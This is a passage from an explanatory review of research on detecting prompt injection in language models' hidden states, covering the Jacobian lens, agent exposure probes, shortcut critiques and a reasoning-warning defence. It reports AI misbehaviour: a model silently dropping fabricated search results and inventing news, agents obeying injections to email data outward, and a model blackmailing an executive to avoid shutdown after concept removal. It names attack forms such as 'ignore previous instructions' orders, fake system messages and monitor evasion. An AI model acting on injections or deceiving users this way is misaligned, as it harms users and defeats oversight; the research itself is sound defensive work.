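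A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix what a direction generally makes the model say with what the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Averaging keeps the general part. The lens then applies the matrix to any hidden state from that layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Multiplying by J_ℓ translates the hidden state, norm rescales the result as the model normally does before output, and W_U scores every token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does in role probes.

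Suppose hidden states had only two entries and the vocabulary only three words. If the hidden state is (0.5, 0.8) and the rows of J are (1, 0) and (0.8, 2), the translated state is (0.5, 2.0). If the rows of W_U are (0, 1) for "fake", (2, 0) for "invoice" and (0, −0.5) for "Friday", then without the rescaling the scores are 2, 1 and −1. Softmax gives "fake" about 71%, "invoice" 26% and "Friday" the rest, so "fake" comes first on the list.

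The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any hidden state. The J-space is therefore limited to the points that a mixture of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can reach without negative weights. Such a mixture never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states.

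Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often contain abstract concepts, and in the last few layers they contain predictions of the next token instead.

### The fabricated search results

The injection case comes from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor then returned made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 mentioned none of this in its answer and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had invented.

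In intermediate layers, "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" dominated the list at a token inside the fabricated results, along with the Chinese character for "fake". Gupta and Tembey later built a detector around the six English words. When the user asked whether the model had not seen the results, the list at the question mark contained "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

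The paper attributes this case's readouts to Sonnet 4.5 in an overview figure, but its detailed account names Opus 4.5 and links the transcript to that model's system card. Opus 4.5 therefore almost certainly wrote the answer. The figure's caption may be a mistake, or the team may have also run the transcript through Sonnet 4.5.

The case is good evidence of recognition, since a reader could not have told from the answer that the model had represented the results as fake. It is less typical as a prompt injection because the results, as the paper describes them, made false claims but gave no instructions for the model to obey. Although the model recognised the fakes, it gave the user invented news instead of a warning.

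Gurnee and colleagues say that the recognition led the model to omit the results. That is plausible, but they don't report removing "fake" and "injection" from the hidden states to see whether the answer changed. "Fake" alone also wouldn't show what the model had represented as fake, though "prompt" and "injection" make that clearer here. In another of their transcripts, "fake" appeared when the model seemed to register that a scenario was staged, and in a third it appeared while the model was planting a fabricated bug in some code.

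The paper shows the two words in one transcript and doesn't count how often they appear for other injections or for honest search results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes them more broadly as what appears when Claude reads manipulated search results.

### Instructions that change the list but not the output

Separate experiments tested whether an instruction can change a model's hidden states while its output stays the same. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the lens's word list across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. The words "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine" appeared in other layers. In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the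 rest of the word the model was copying.

When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the list at the same point went from "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. The model had done the calculation while writing about a painting. Unlike the decoy puzzles of Kumar and colleagues, this calculation added no reasoning tokens, so counting tokens would not detect it.

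Silent tasks can interfere with each other. When the model had to do the sum and concentrate on citrus fruits at the same time, the answer to the sum reached the top five in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The drop for the fruit was smaller.

Telling the model not to think of something worked poorly. The team compared several kinds of wording:

- Simply mentioning a concept put it on the list in most trials, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it.
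- Forbidding the model to think about the concept left it there about as often as mentioning it.
- Calling the concept irrelevant to the task worked much better, though it still appeared more often than when the prompt never mentioned it.

In another test, the model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied every sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept, and both were much rarer before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team tentatively interprets these words as a reaction to the failed suppression, but they could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

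These results suggest reading the list for an injected email with some care. "Forward" may appear only because the email contains the word, so its presence doesn't show whether the model plans to obey. "Fake" is more informative when the email doesn't contain it.

A word's absence from the list is also hard to interpret. The team showed the model the same passage after two different questions. When the question asked for the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three points in the passage. When the question asked only for the next word, no such word appeared, although the model correctly supplied an adjective. Likewise, an assistant asked only to summarise an email might treat part of it as suspicious without "fake" appearing on the list.

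The instructions to think or not to think about something were all in the prompt, as if from a user, rather than in a document or a tool result. We can therefore only infer that an injected instruction could trigger the same unspoken processing. There is some support for this, because merely mentioning a concept was often enough to activate it in the model, and Ye and colleagues found that tool tags alone don't stop text from registering as a user's. But instruction-hierarchy training teaches models to disregard orders in tool results, which might weaken the effect. One could test this by putting the citrus instruction in the supplier's email and applying the lens while the assistant writes its summary.

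### Swapping and removing J-space content

A word on the list might only accompany a computation that happens elsewhere. To test this, the team swapped one concept for another inside the hidden states. They measured how strongly a hidden state points along each concept's J-lens vector, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged.

One prompt was about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". "Spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

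The "spider" vector may already contain a little of the answer "8". To test this, the team also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the unspoken intermediate, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

The team then found directions for the intermediates without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and that figure fell to 6% when the team kept the J-space part from changing in response.

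Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token gave a similar division. When they were removed from the most layers, the model answered almost none of the questions that need an unspoken intermediate step correctly. It was worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its ability to judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract an answer from a passage was almost unaffected. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

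An assistant therefore probably needs the J-space to summarise the supplier's email well, but may not need it to copy out a delivery date. Similarly, an agent that routinely forwards invoices on request might follow an injected order to forward one without any revealing word appearing in the list. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar warning about bad behaviour that a model has practised until it is automatic.

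In one experiment, a model read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France without naming it, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, the removal made it roughly five times as likely to name France, averaged over 63 such items. Removing another concept of the same kind had a smaller effect. If ignoring an injection works the same way, a model may have to represent the injected content to keep it out of the answer.

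The closest test of whether "fake" affects the model's behavior used a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the team removed those words and related ones from the hidden states, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objects that the change may just have stopped the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would have affected what it did. He still expects some real effect.

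Results from another group limit how far the swap experiments generalise. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model gave an accepting response, which was 46.7% of the time before any swap. Swapping only the J-space part of the hidden state left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole state. The J-space part therefore carried almost none of the effect, although the lens still produced readable words such as "but" and "incorrectly". Deciding whether to trust a tool result might be more like this task than like counting a spider's legs. If so, the lens's word list could describe the decision while having little effect on it.

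### What the list can miss

The lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries and "blackmail" appears as "black". Its lists also don't show how the words relate. From "fake", "invoice" and "email", an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had represented the invoice or the email as fake. Some lists make no sense, and the team hasn't measured how often this happens.

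The lens's noise in the first third of the network is a particular problem for studying injections. TaskTracker's probes already worked well at layer 7, less than a quarter of the way through a 32-layer model such as Mistral 7B. The lens gives nothing readable at that depth in Sonnet 4.5. These are different models, but an injection may well leave a trace that a probe can detect in layers too early for the lens to read. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read content that is there.

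The averaging may also favour effects that arrive soon. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the largest values in the Jacobians are concentrated at short distances between tokens and at a few specific positions. The standard lens also uses passages of only 128 tokens, so the average excludes an effect that arrives a thousand tokens later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) is more favourable, describing the lens as better than other linear methods at finding slowly changing features that affect the output. Neither paper settles whether the lens would show an instruction meant to take effect only when the user says "thanks".

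### An independent replication

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used only 25 passages to build a Jacobian lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They report their results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of outside reviews that Anthropic invited.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
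|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model what to think about while it copies | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Dividing the layers into early, middle and late bands | Similar but less clean |
| Swapping an unspoken intermediate in a factual question | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
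| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for factual questions is weaker support than it looks, because if swapping the answer always works better, the apparent effect of the intermediate could come from its similarity to the answer, as with France and Paris. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and thinks the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may have come from mistakes by the team or from using a less capable model. None of the replicated experiments involved an injection.

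Nanda was nevertheless "very impressed" by the injection case, because he would not have thought, when first reading the transcript, that the model had taken the search results for an attack. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and he expects false positives.

A reader who commented on the review tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this on new examples, while a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader set in advance. The lens did not seem to falsely detect hidden behaviour in the control examples, which is better than Nanda had predicted. This is one informal test of a different behaviour, but it shows why researchers should compare the lens with methods that analyse only the text.

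### Tools that write phrases and sentences

Gurnee and colleagues also built two extensions that can identify words and phrases longer than a single token. The template lens has a fixed vocabulary of about 12,700 words, including long ones, and returns "blackmail" where the original lens returns "black". The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose whole phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing". Both take more resources to build than the original lens.

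A natural language autoencoder goes further and describes a hidden state in ordinary prose. One model writes the description, and a second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together and rewards accurate reconstruction. The reward doesn't require the description to be true as a human reader would understand it, so the first model can add plausible details that the second learns to use or ignore.

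In one comparison, an automated investigator used the Jacobian lens and the autoencoder separately to assess 18 claims about six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts. It scored much lower on one involving reward hacking (4.5 out of 10, against 10.0) and on one in which the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (6.0 against 9.9). The test favoured the autoencoder because the correct answers came from its earlier findings.

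In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested an autoencoder on injections planted in medical documents. The model under attack, Gemma-3-27B, answered questions about hospital discharge letters. Some injections made it leave out the patient's illnesses, and others made it recommend a particular drug. The injections either imposed a persona, for example through a style guide that called for reassuring language, or used control tokens, the special markers that structure a conversation. Another language model then looked for signs of manipulation in either the autoencoder's descriptions or the answer, without seeing the letter.

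| Injection in the letter | Flagged from descriptions | Flagged from answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, illness task | 2% | 0% |
| Leave out illnesses, persona | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out illnesses, control tokens | 90% | 2% |
| None, drug task | 2% | 4% |
| Recommend a drug, persona | 78% | 24% |
| Recommend a drug, control tokens | 14% | 0% |

The gap for omitted illnesses is very large, but the answers looked more innocent than they were because the judge did not see the letter. In one example, the patient had kidney cancer and the answer contained only general reassurance. Anyone comparing the answer with the letter would have noticed the omission. The descriptions of that answer's hidden states included "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", which describes what the model was doing but doesn't show that it had recognised an attack. The autoencoder therefore detected the injection's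 influence in a model that was complying with it.

The drug recommendation delivered by control tokens is the most worrying case. The attack worked in all 50 letters and the answers read like ordinary medical advice, but the descriptions revealed it in only seven. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged the descriptions for this attack 12% of the time, the same rate as for clean letters.

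## Agents whose hidden states register an injection they then obey

In the medical-letter experiment, hidden states could reveal an injection's effect while the model complied with it, but that model only answered questions about one document at a time. An agent reads many tool results, most of them harmless, over several turns, and a detector must identify the turn at which an injection arrives. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify that turn. The probes scored well even on agents that often obeyed the injections, a mismatch the team calls the knowledge–action gap.

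### Labelling what the agent has just read

The team ran eight open-weight models in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces, combining each workplace with six attack wordings and four system prompts. Two of the system prompts told the agent to be wary of instructions in outside content. One attack wording didn't suit the simulated office, which left 92 combinations. The team planned about 61,600 runs for each model except Kimi-K3, the largest, which had fewer.

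Each turn at which the agent is about to write counts as one example. The label is positive if the latest tool result contains an injection and negative otherwise, whatever the agent does next. Suppose the email assistant reads the supplier's email, which contains the injected line, and then checks the delivery date against a calendar. The turn after the email is labeled positive, but the turn after the calendar check is labeled negative, even though the injected line is still in the context.

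The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the reading pass, at a token next to the point where the agent's reply begins. Each layer has its own probe. Training minimises the average of

loss = −[ y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for an exposed turn and 0 for any other, and p is the probe's estimated probability of exposure. If the probe's estimate is 0.82, the loss is 0.20 when the tool result did contain an injection and 1.71 when it did not, so confident mistakes are expensive.

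The team trained the probes on only eight of the 92 combinations. These eight covered two environments (the office suite and the Slack workspace), two attack wordings and two system prompts. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which the environment, attack wording and system prompt were all new, so every test run took place in the bank or the travel agency.

The four test attacks are only partly new. Two of them reuse a long message from one of the training attacks, which poses as a note from the user and follows a preamble. One omits the preamble, and the other adds a list of tool calls. The remaining two, an order to ignore previous instructions and a fake system message, are more clearly different.

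### Scores across eight models

These are the results on the strictest test, and how often each agent carried out the attacker's goal in runs where it encountered an injection.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 | 13.0% |
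| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 | 12.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.949 | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.977 | 1.5% |

A more readable signal didn't go with safer behaviour. Qwen3-8B's probe beat GLM-5.2's, yet Qwen3-8B obeyed about 60 times as often.

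The scores are somewhat inflated because Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its score on the same test. The choice of layer made little difference for Qwen3-8B, whose probes averaged 0.948 across all layers and reached 0.976 at the best one in a separate comparison of reading positions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average was 0.718 and the best was 0.926, so a poorly chosen layer could ruin the detector. The researchers present the scores as the strongest signal in each model and recommend choosing the layer on separate data before deployment. Their paper also gives two values for Kimi-K3, 0.977 in the main text and 0.960 in an appendix.

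The probes transferred well. A GLM-5.2 probe trained on just one combination scored 0.944. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, without retraining. The team also translated AgentDojo into Chinese. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on the Chinese version, and one trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version.

When Qwen3-8B read transcripts that other agents had produced, its probe did about as well as each agent's own probe. This could help someone monitor a closed model. It also suggests that much of the signal comes from the text itself and would appear in any competent model that read it.

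In one test, another language model kept rewriting the injected tool result until the agent carried out the attacker's goal. For example, an order to send Alice a link became a "pending action" listed among someone's contact details. The team kept 500 successful runs for each of two models, and the existing probes scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. In another test, the team added the sentence "Do not encode IPI exposure awareness in latent space" to every injection (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection), and the scores were 1.000 on Qwen and 0.956 on Gemma. That sentence would be unusual in a tool result, so it may have made the injections easier to detect.

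The added sentence was an explicit attempt to suppress the signal, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither attack's wording was optimised against the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's score would look for wording that works and goes undetected. Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues on optimising inputs so that hidden states look harmless to a monitor.

### Banners, position and length

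Two months earlier, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warned in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that scores like these may have little to do with an attack's meaning. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads web pages as screenshots and text. Some attacks were banners drawn on the screenshot, and a linear probe separated pages with these banners from ordinary pages with an AUROC of 0.998.

The team then replaced the malicious banner with others in the same place and ran the same probe.

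| Banner | AUROC against ordinary pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish, so its 0.998 score probably reflects mostly the appearance of a text banner. It did rank malicious banners somewhat above harmless instructions, so Li and colleagues do not rule out some sensitivity to meaning. Neither comparison is precise, because the test used only 20 page-browsing sequences and five harmless instructions.

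For attacks in the page's text or in a tool result, the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a baseline using four simple measures of length and position reached 1.000. The baseline's perfect score is partly built in, because one measure was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A more useful test compared the malicious text with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length. The probe ranked the harmless text higher more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

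Dong and colleagues replied by varying the amount of training data. With few examples, the Qwen3-8B probe's score on its training data rose quickly while its score on the strict test lagged, as one would expect if it was learning quirks of the training set. With more examples, the gap narrowed. They point out that Li and colleagues had only 80 such sequences.

This is good evidence that the probe didn't just memorise a few tasks, but it answers only part of the objection. If injections always arrive at a similar point in the conversation, in both the training and test data, a probe that learned to detect that point would do well on both, and the gap between its scores would narrow in the same way. Transfer to a new workplace or attack wording doesn't rule this out if the timing stays the same.

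In October, Kale and Vishwanath tested for shared shortcuts by rerunning the team's pipeline on six open models. They fitted a classifier to seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length. The classifier had no access to the model or the words, and it scored between 0.91 and 0.98. A classifier using position alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

The researchers then compared each attack with its clean twin, which is the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also tested harmless notices in the attack's format and ordinary instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then added clean twins and harmless notices to the probe's negative examples and retrained it. The figures are medians across the six models, with an alarm threshold of 0.5 probability.

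| | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notices flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

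The shortcut objection is therefore largely right about the near-perfect scores, and Dong and colleagues' reply doesn't meet it. But a signal remains when the shortcut is gone, since even the standard probe ranks most attacks above their clean twins. Its strength varies by model. In new applications, the standard probe's AUROC against clean twins was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B. (On another set of attacks and two newer models, Gupta and Tembey got 0.836 and 0.683 from an adapted exposure probe.)

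Detecting these attacks may not require hidden states. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on the same improved data, separated attacks from their clean twins in new applications with an AUROC of 0.99. However, at the 0.5 threshold it flagged none of the plain-text attacks in those applications, while the retrained probe flagged 58%.

According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, and a typical system sends whatever a probe flags to a slower, more expensive check. False alarms therefore add delay and expense.

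### Asking the model what the probe has found

A probe that responds to instructions in tool results might be tracking something the model represents as an attack, or just the presence of an instruction. Dong and colleagues compared the probe's scores with the model's answers to forced choices. They wrote 128 statements, 96 about injections and 32 on unrelated matters. At the point where the model would begin its private reasoning, they inserted a short first-person passage that ended with a choice between a statement and its opposite, labelled A and B. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, then swapped the letters and averaged the results in case the model favoured one letter.

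Each statement received a score of

√(α × γ)

Here α is the strength of the rank correlation between the model's belief in the statement and the probe's score. The other term, γ, measures how well the belief alone identifies exposed turns, and equals 2 × AUROC − 1, or zero if that is negative. On Qwen3-8B, the top statement was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond". Its AUROC was 0.947, which gives a γ of 0.894, and with an α of 0.421 its combined score was 0.61.

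The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first on any model. It came third on gpt-oss-20b and 87th on Gemma-4-31B. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes capture more specific cues, which differ between models.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the 96 statements are near-paraphrases of one another, so no single one was likely to win. On Kimi-K3, the general statement came fourth with 0.673, just behind the winner's 0.706. On gpt-oss-20b, the winner was "A tool result appears to contain malicious instructions", which is nearly the same idea. The question may also have prompted the model to look for an attack it would otherwise have missed.

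Qwen3-8B's top statement is informative, though, because it doesn't mention danger and would be equally true of a harmless notice addressed to the assistant. This fits Kale and Vishwanath's finding that the standard probe on this model flagged 87% of harmless notices in new applications. For Qwen3-8B at least, a high probe score is better evidence that injected text is present than that the model recognizes it as dangerous.

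Dong and colleagues also noticed that attacks succeeded less often against models whose top statement was about the agent's own next step, such as a risk that injected instructions were influencing its planned response. These models, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Perhaps an agent is safer when it connects the injection to what it is about to do. But Qwen3.5-2B, whose top statement was about untrusted content addressing the assistant, had an attack success rate of 3.0%, almost the same as Gemma-4-31B's 2.8%. It also completed only 55% of its users' tasks, so it may have resisted attacks partly because it was less capable.

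### Recognition without a safe action

The agent's written reasoning is more direct evidence of recognition. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the agent's reasoning and next action at each turn, without showing it how the run ended. The 634 flagged turns from Qwen3-8B that Gupta and Tembey cite come from this study.

In 298 turns (47.0%), the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but took a non-defensive action. In another 196 (30.9%), it never discussed the risk, and in 26 of those it wrote no reasoning at all. It decided against the injected instruction and acted safely in only the remaining 140 (22.1%).

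The 78% is not an obedience rate, because the attack sometimes failed even without a proper defence. When GPT-5.4 found a proper defence, the attack went on to fail 92.9% of the time, but those turns made up only 47.8% of all turns from runs in which the attack failed. These percentages imply that about 142 of the 494 turns without a proper defence also came from such runs. The team also drew the turns from especially difficult combinations, so the shares don't describe Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour.

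The 47.0% figure is still the best evidence here that an agent can recognise an injection without resisting it, because the agent wrote down its suspicion and then took no effective action. The 30.9% figure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have represented the text as suspicious without saying so, or the probe may have responded only to the presence of an instruction in the tool result.

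To find out when the signal arises, Dong and colleagues replayed their training and test turns through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have had no post-training. New probes scored 0.964 and 0.945, about as high as on the finished models. The team infers that pre-training already gives a model latent knowledge of injections, and suggests that post-training doesn't reliably connect this knowledge to safe actions.

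"Knowledge" may be too strong a word, because these scores, too, could reflect shortcuts such as position and length, which a base model can represent as well as a post-trained one can. The claim about post-training is a hypothesis. One could test it by post-training two copies of a base model differently and comparing how they act on the same signal.

### A decision that forms during the reasoning

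The team also trained Qwen3-8B probes on two other labels. Across the held-out tests, probes for an injection anywhere earlier in the conversation scored 0.874 to 0.932, and probes for whether the attack would eventually succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891. Probes for a newly arrived injection scored 0.959 to 0.976.

One reason that success is harder to predict is that the agent may not have settled on an action when the probe reads its hidden state. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of the outcome is already fixed at that point. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment the agent read an injection, then let it continue several times from exactly the same state. If p is the share of continuations in which the agent complies, the fixed share is

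V = variance of p across states ÷ [ m(1 − m) ]

where m is the overall compliance rate. Suppose there are two emails, and the agent always obeys one and never obeys the other. Then m is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and V is 1, so the email determines everything. If the agent obeys one email 80% of the time and the other 20%, the variance is 0.09 and V is only 0.36.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without private reasoning. With reasoning turned on, as it was in Dong and colleagues' experiments, V fell to 0.62. Even a perfect probe at that point would therefore fail to predict many outcomes, because they depend on what the agent writes afterward.

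Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning short at different points and resampled the rest. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved about a third of the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, and the first 70% resolved 62%. The agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted. An early mention of the attack is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do, which makes the 47.0% less surprising.

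More reasoning doesn't reliably protect against injections either. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% on Qwen3-8B but raised it from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wen and colleagues found that, within a single pass through the model, signs of an attack appear in earlier layers than the decision to obey it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar order for a command's role, which is whether it is an instruction to carry out or text to summarise. They trained probes to tell the two roles apart, and reversed the link between quotation marks and role between training and testing so that a probe relying on formatting would fail. The probe on Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.924, while a classifier given only features such as length, punctuation and format scored 0.508.

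To test where this information matters, the team used pairs of prompts that called for different tools, a weather service and a calculator. They replaced only the component of one prompt's hidden state along the role direction with the same component from the other. Up to layer 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs. Both prompts were ordinary user requests with the same role, so swapping role information alone should not have had this effect. The direction probably also carries information about the choice of tool, so the result is better evidence of which layers control the action than of what controls it.

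### A warning inserted into the reasoning

Dong and colleagues built a defence on the idea that if the decision forms while the agent reasons, a warning at the start of the reasoning might change it. When the probe's estimate exceeds 0.5, the software inserts a few first-person sentences at the start of the agent's private reasoning. In them the agent notes that it has just seen untrusted content that may contain a side task, resolves not to carry out any such task, and returns to the user's request. The agent then continues reasoning. The warning stays active for the next three turns.

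The team tested six models on eight of the hardest combinations and compared several alternatives, including a safety reminder attached to every tool result and the same warning at the start of every turn. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | Reminder in tool results | Warning at every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
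|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
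| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The warning accounts for the large reduction in attacks, since showing it at every turn stopped about as many attacks as showing it only when the probe fired. The probe helps with ordinary tasks, which the agent completes less often when it repeatedly warns itself about nonexistent attacks. On Qwen3-8B, using the probe raised the completion rate for these tasks from 54.3% to 69.1%.

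On the largest Qwen model and on Gemma-4-31B, the simple reminder did nearly as well as the probe and the warning together. Each completion rate comes from 291 runs and has a margin of error of up to about six points, so small differences between these rates, including Qwen3-8B's apparent gain over no defence, could be noise.

The warning states plainly that the agent may have read an injection, and it works even without a probe. The results therefore don't quite support Dong and colleagues' view that the defence connects the model's hidden signal to its actions. A simpler explanation is that the agent acts more safely when its own reasoning begins with a firm resolution to do so.

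Some of the remaining harm to ordinary tasks may come from false alarms. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, standard probes with the same 0.5 threshold flagged 16% to 35% of normal tool outputs, depending on the model and application. If the team's probes behaved similarly, many harmless runs would include the warning, especially because it lasts for several turns. A probe trained with clean twins might therefore improve the defence even if the warning stayed the same.

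The warning can also fail after the agent has accepted it. The team examined 108 Qwen3-8B runs in which the agent received the warning and still carried out the attack. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. After the warning, the agent restated the request, compared four restaurants and chose one, without mentioning the injected task. It then emailed the details to an outside address under the subject line "All messages with Travel Agency", which the team identifies as the attacker's goal resurfacing. A monitor reading only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong until the email went out.

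## What refusal training changes and what it leaves in place

Dong and colleagues found agents that obeyed an injection even though their hidden states registered it. Refusal training raises the opposite problem, because a model that behaves well after training may still process harmful text much as it did before and just not act on it. Its outputs can look the same as those of a model whose processing the training changed.

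"Processing" can mean several things. Suppose a user asks a chat model how to steal someone's identity, and the model declines. We could make three claims about what happened inside it, and a fourth about injections:

- The model represented the topic, identity theft.
- The model recognised that the request was harmful.
- The model formed the content of an answer, such as the steps involved, and then withheld it.
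- A model that ignores an injected task in its output still carries out the task internally.

The topic claim is close to trivial, because a model can hardly decline a request appropriately without representing what the request is about. The other three claims each need their own evidence.

Refusing a harmful request also differs from ignoring an injection, because an instruction to forward an invoice isn't harmful in itself. A model could be excellent at recognising harm and still fail to flag the supplier's email. Nearly all experiments on refusal use harmful requests from a user, so they apply to injections only by analogy.

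### The refusal direction

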